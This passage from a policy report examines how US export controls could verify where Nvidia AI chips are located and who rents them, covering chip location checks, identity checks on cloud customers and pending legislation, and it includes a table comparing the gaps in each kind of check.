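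Location checks came closer to becoming law in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three of the bills. These are presumably the three under discussion in November, which included the Chip Security Act. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the text, so it was unclear which form of tracking it included.

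### Identity checks on cloud customers

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Johor, but not who is renting it. To establish that, cloud companies would have to verify and report their customers' identities and parent companies, much as banks must know who holds an account. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling on Congress or the Commerce Department to put it into effect.

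The November 2026 rule on remote access gives suppliers a reason to ask whether a data centre's customers have a Chinese parent. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers later changes of use, even if the chip's current holder took no part in the original sale. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law to give it a firmer basis. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that this is a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

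But the rule does not create a register of who rents which chips. A customer renting fewer than about 760 H100s, the rule's threshold, may not appear in any licence file. A Chinese company could also rent through an intermediary that hides its identity, and a cloud company that checked only its direct customer would record the intermediary's name.

The main objections to wider reporting are that it could compromise customers' privacy and expose cloud companies to legal liability. ChinaTalk takes both seriously and wants lawyers and policymakers to design a system that limits these risks. Cloud companies could, for example, report only the total computing power they rent to each Chinese group, without any details of the work. The H200 licences already require a list of remote users, so the idea is not new to exporters. For now, outsiders depend on cloud companies to volunteer such figures,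 and ChinaTalk's own request for them failed.

ChinaTalk also wants the government to make Nvidia disclose who uses the chips of foreign cloud companies in Southeast Asia, but Nvidia may not know. Under its new location requirement, Nvidia would learn where those companies' chips are, but it would have to ask the companies separately for their tenants' names.

### What each check would show

| Check | Where the chip is | Who owns it | Who rents it | Main gap |
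|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales records | Where it was first sent | First buyer | No | Resale and diversion |
| Published customs statistics | Country of import | No | No | Chip models and smuggled goods |
| H200 licence files | Planned destination | Approved buyer | Expected users | Chips sold without these licences |
| On-site inspection | Yes, on that day | Usually | Only if inspectors see the contracts | Chips moved afterwards |
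| Location check | Yes, repeatedly | Not by itself | No | Chips without the tool |
| Identity check on cloud customers | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes | Chips that companies own and use themselves |

For a rented cluster, the location and identity checks would be most useful together. Suppose that a cloud company reports 10,000 B200s in Johor and that ByteDance rents 6,000 of them. The location check could confirm the 10,000, but without the identity check to confirm ByteDance's share, an analyst might credit ByteDance with all of them or none. If analysts had only the identity check, they couldn't tell whether the 6,000 chips were in Johor or had moved to China.

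Neither a requirement for new exports nor an identity check on cloud customers would do much to verify how many chips Chinese companies own on the mainland. Most of these chips are H20s that Nvidia sold before May 2025, so the export requirement would not apply to them. The identity check would not cover them either, because ByteDance and Tencent don't rent them from a foreign cloud company. Unless the companies publish their inventories, outsiders could only estimate how many H20s they hold, even under a strict new law.
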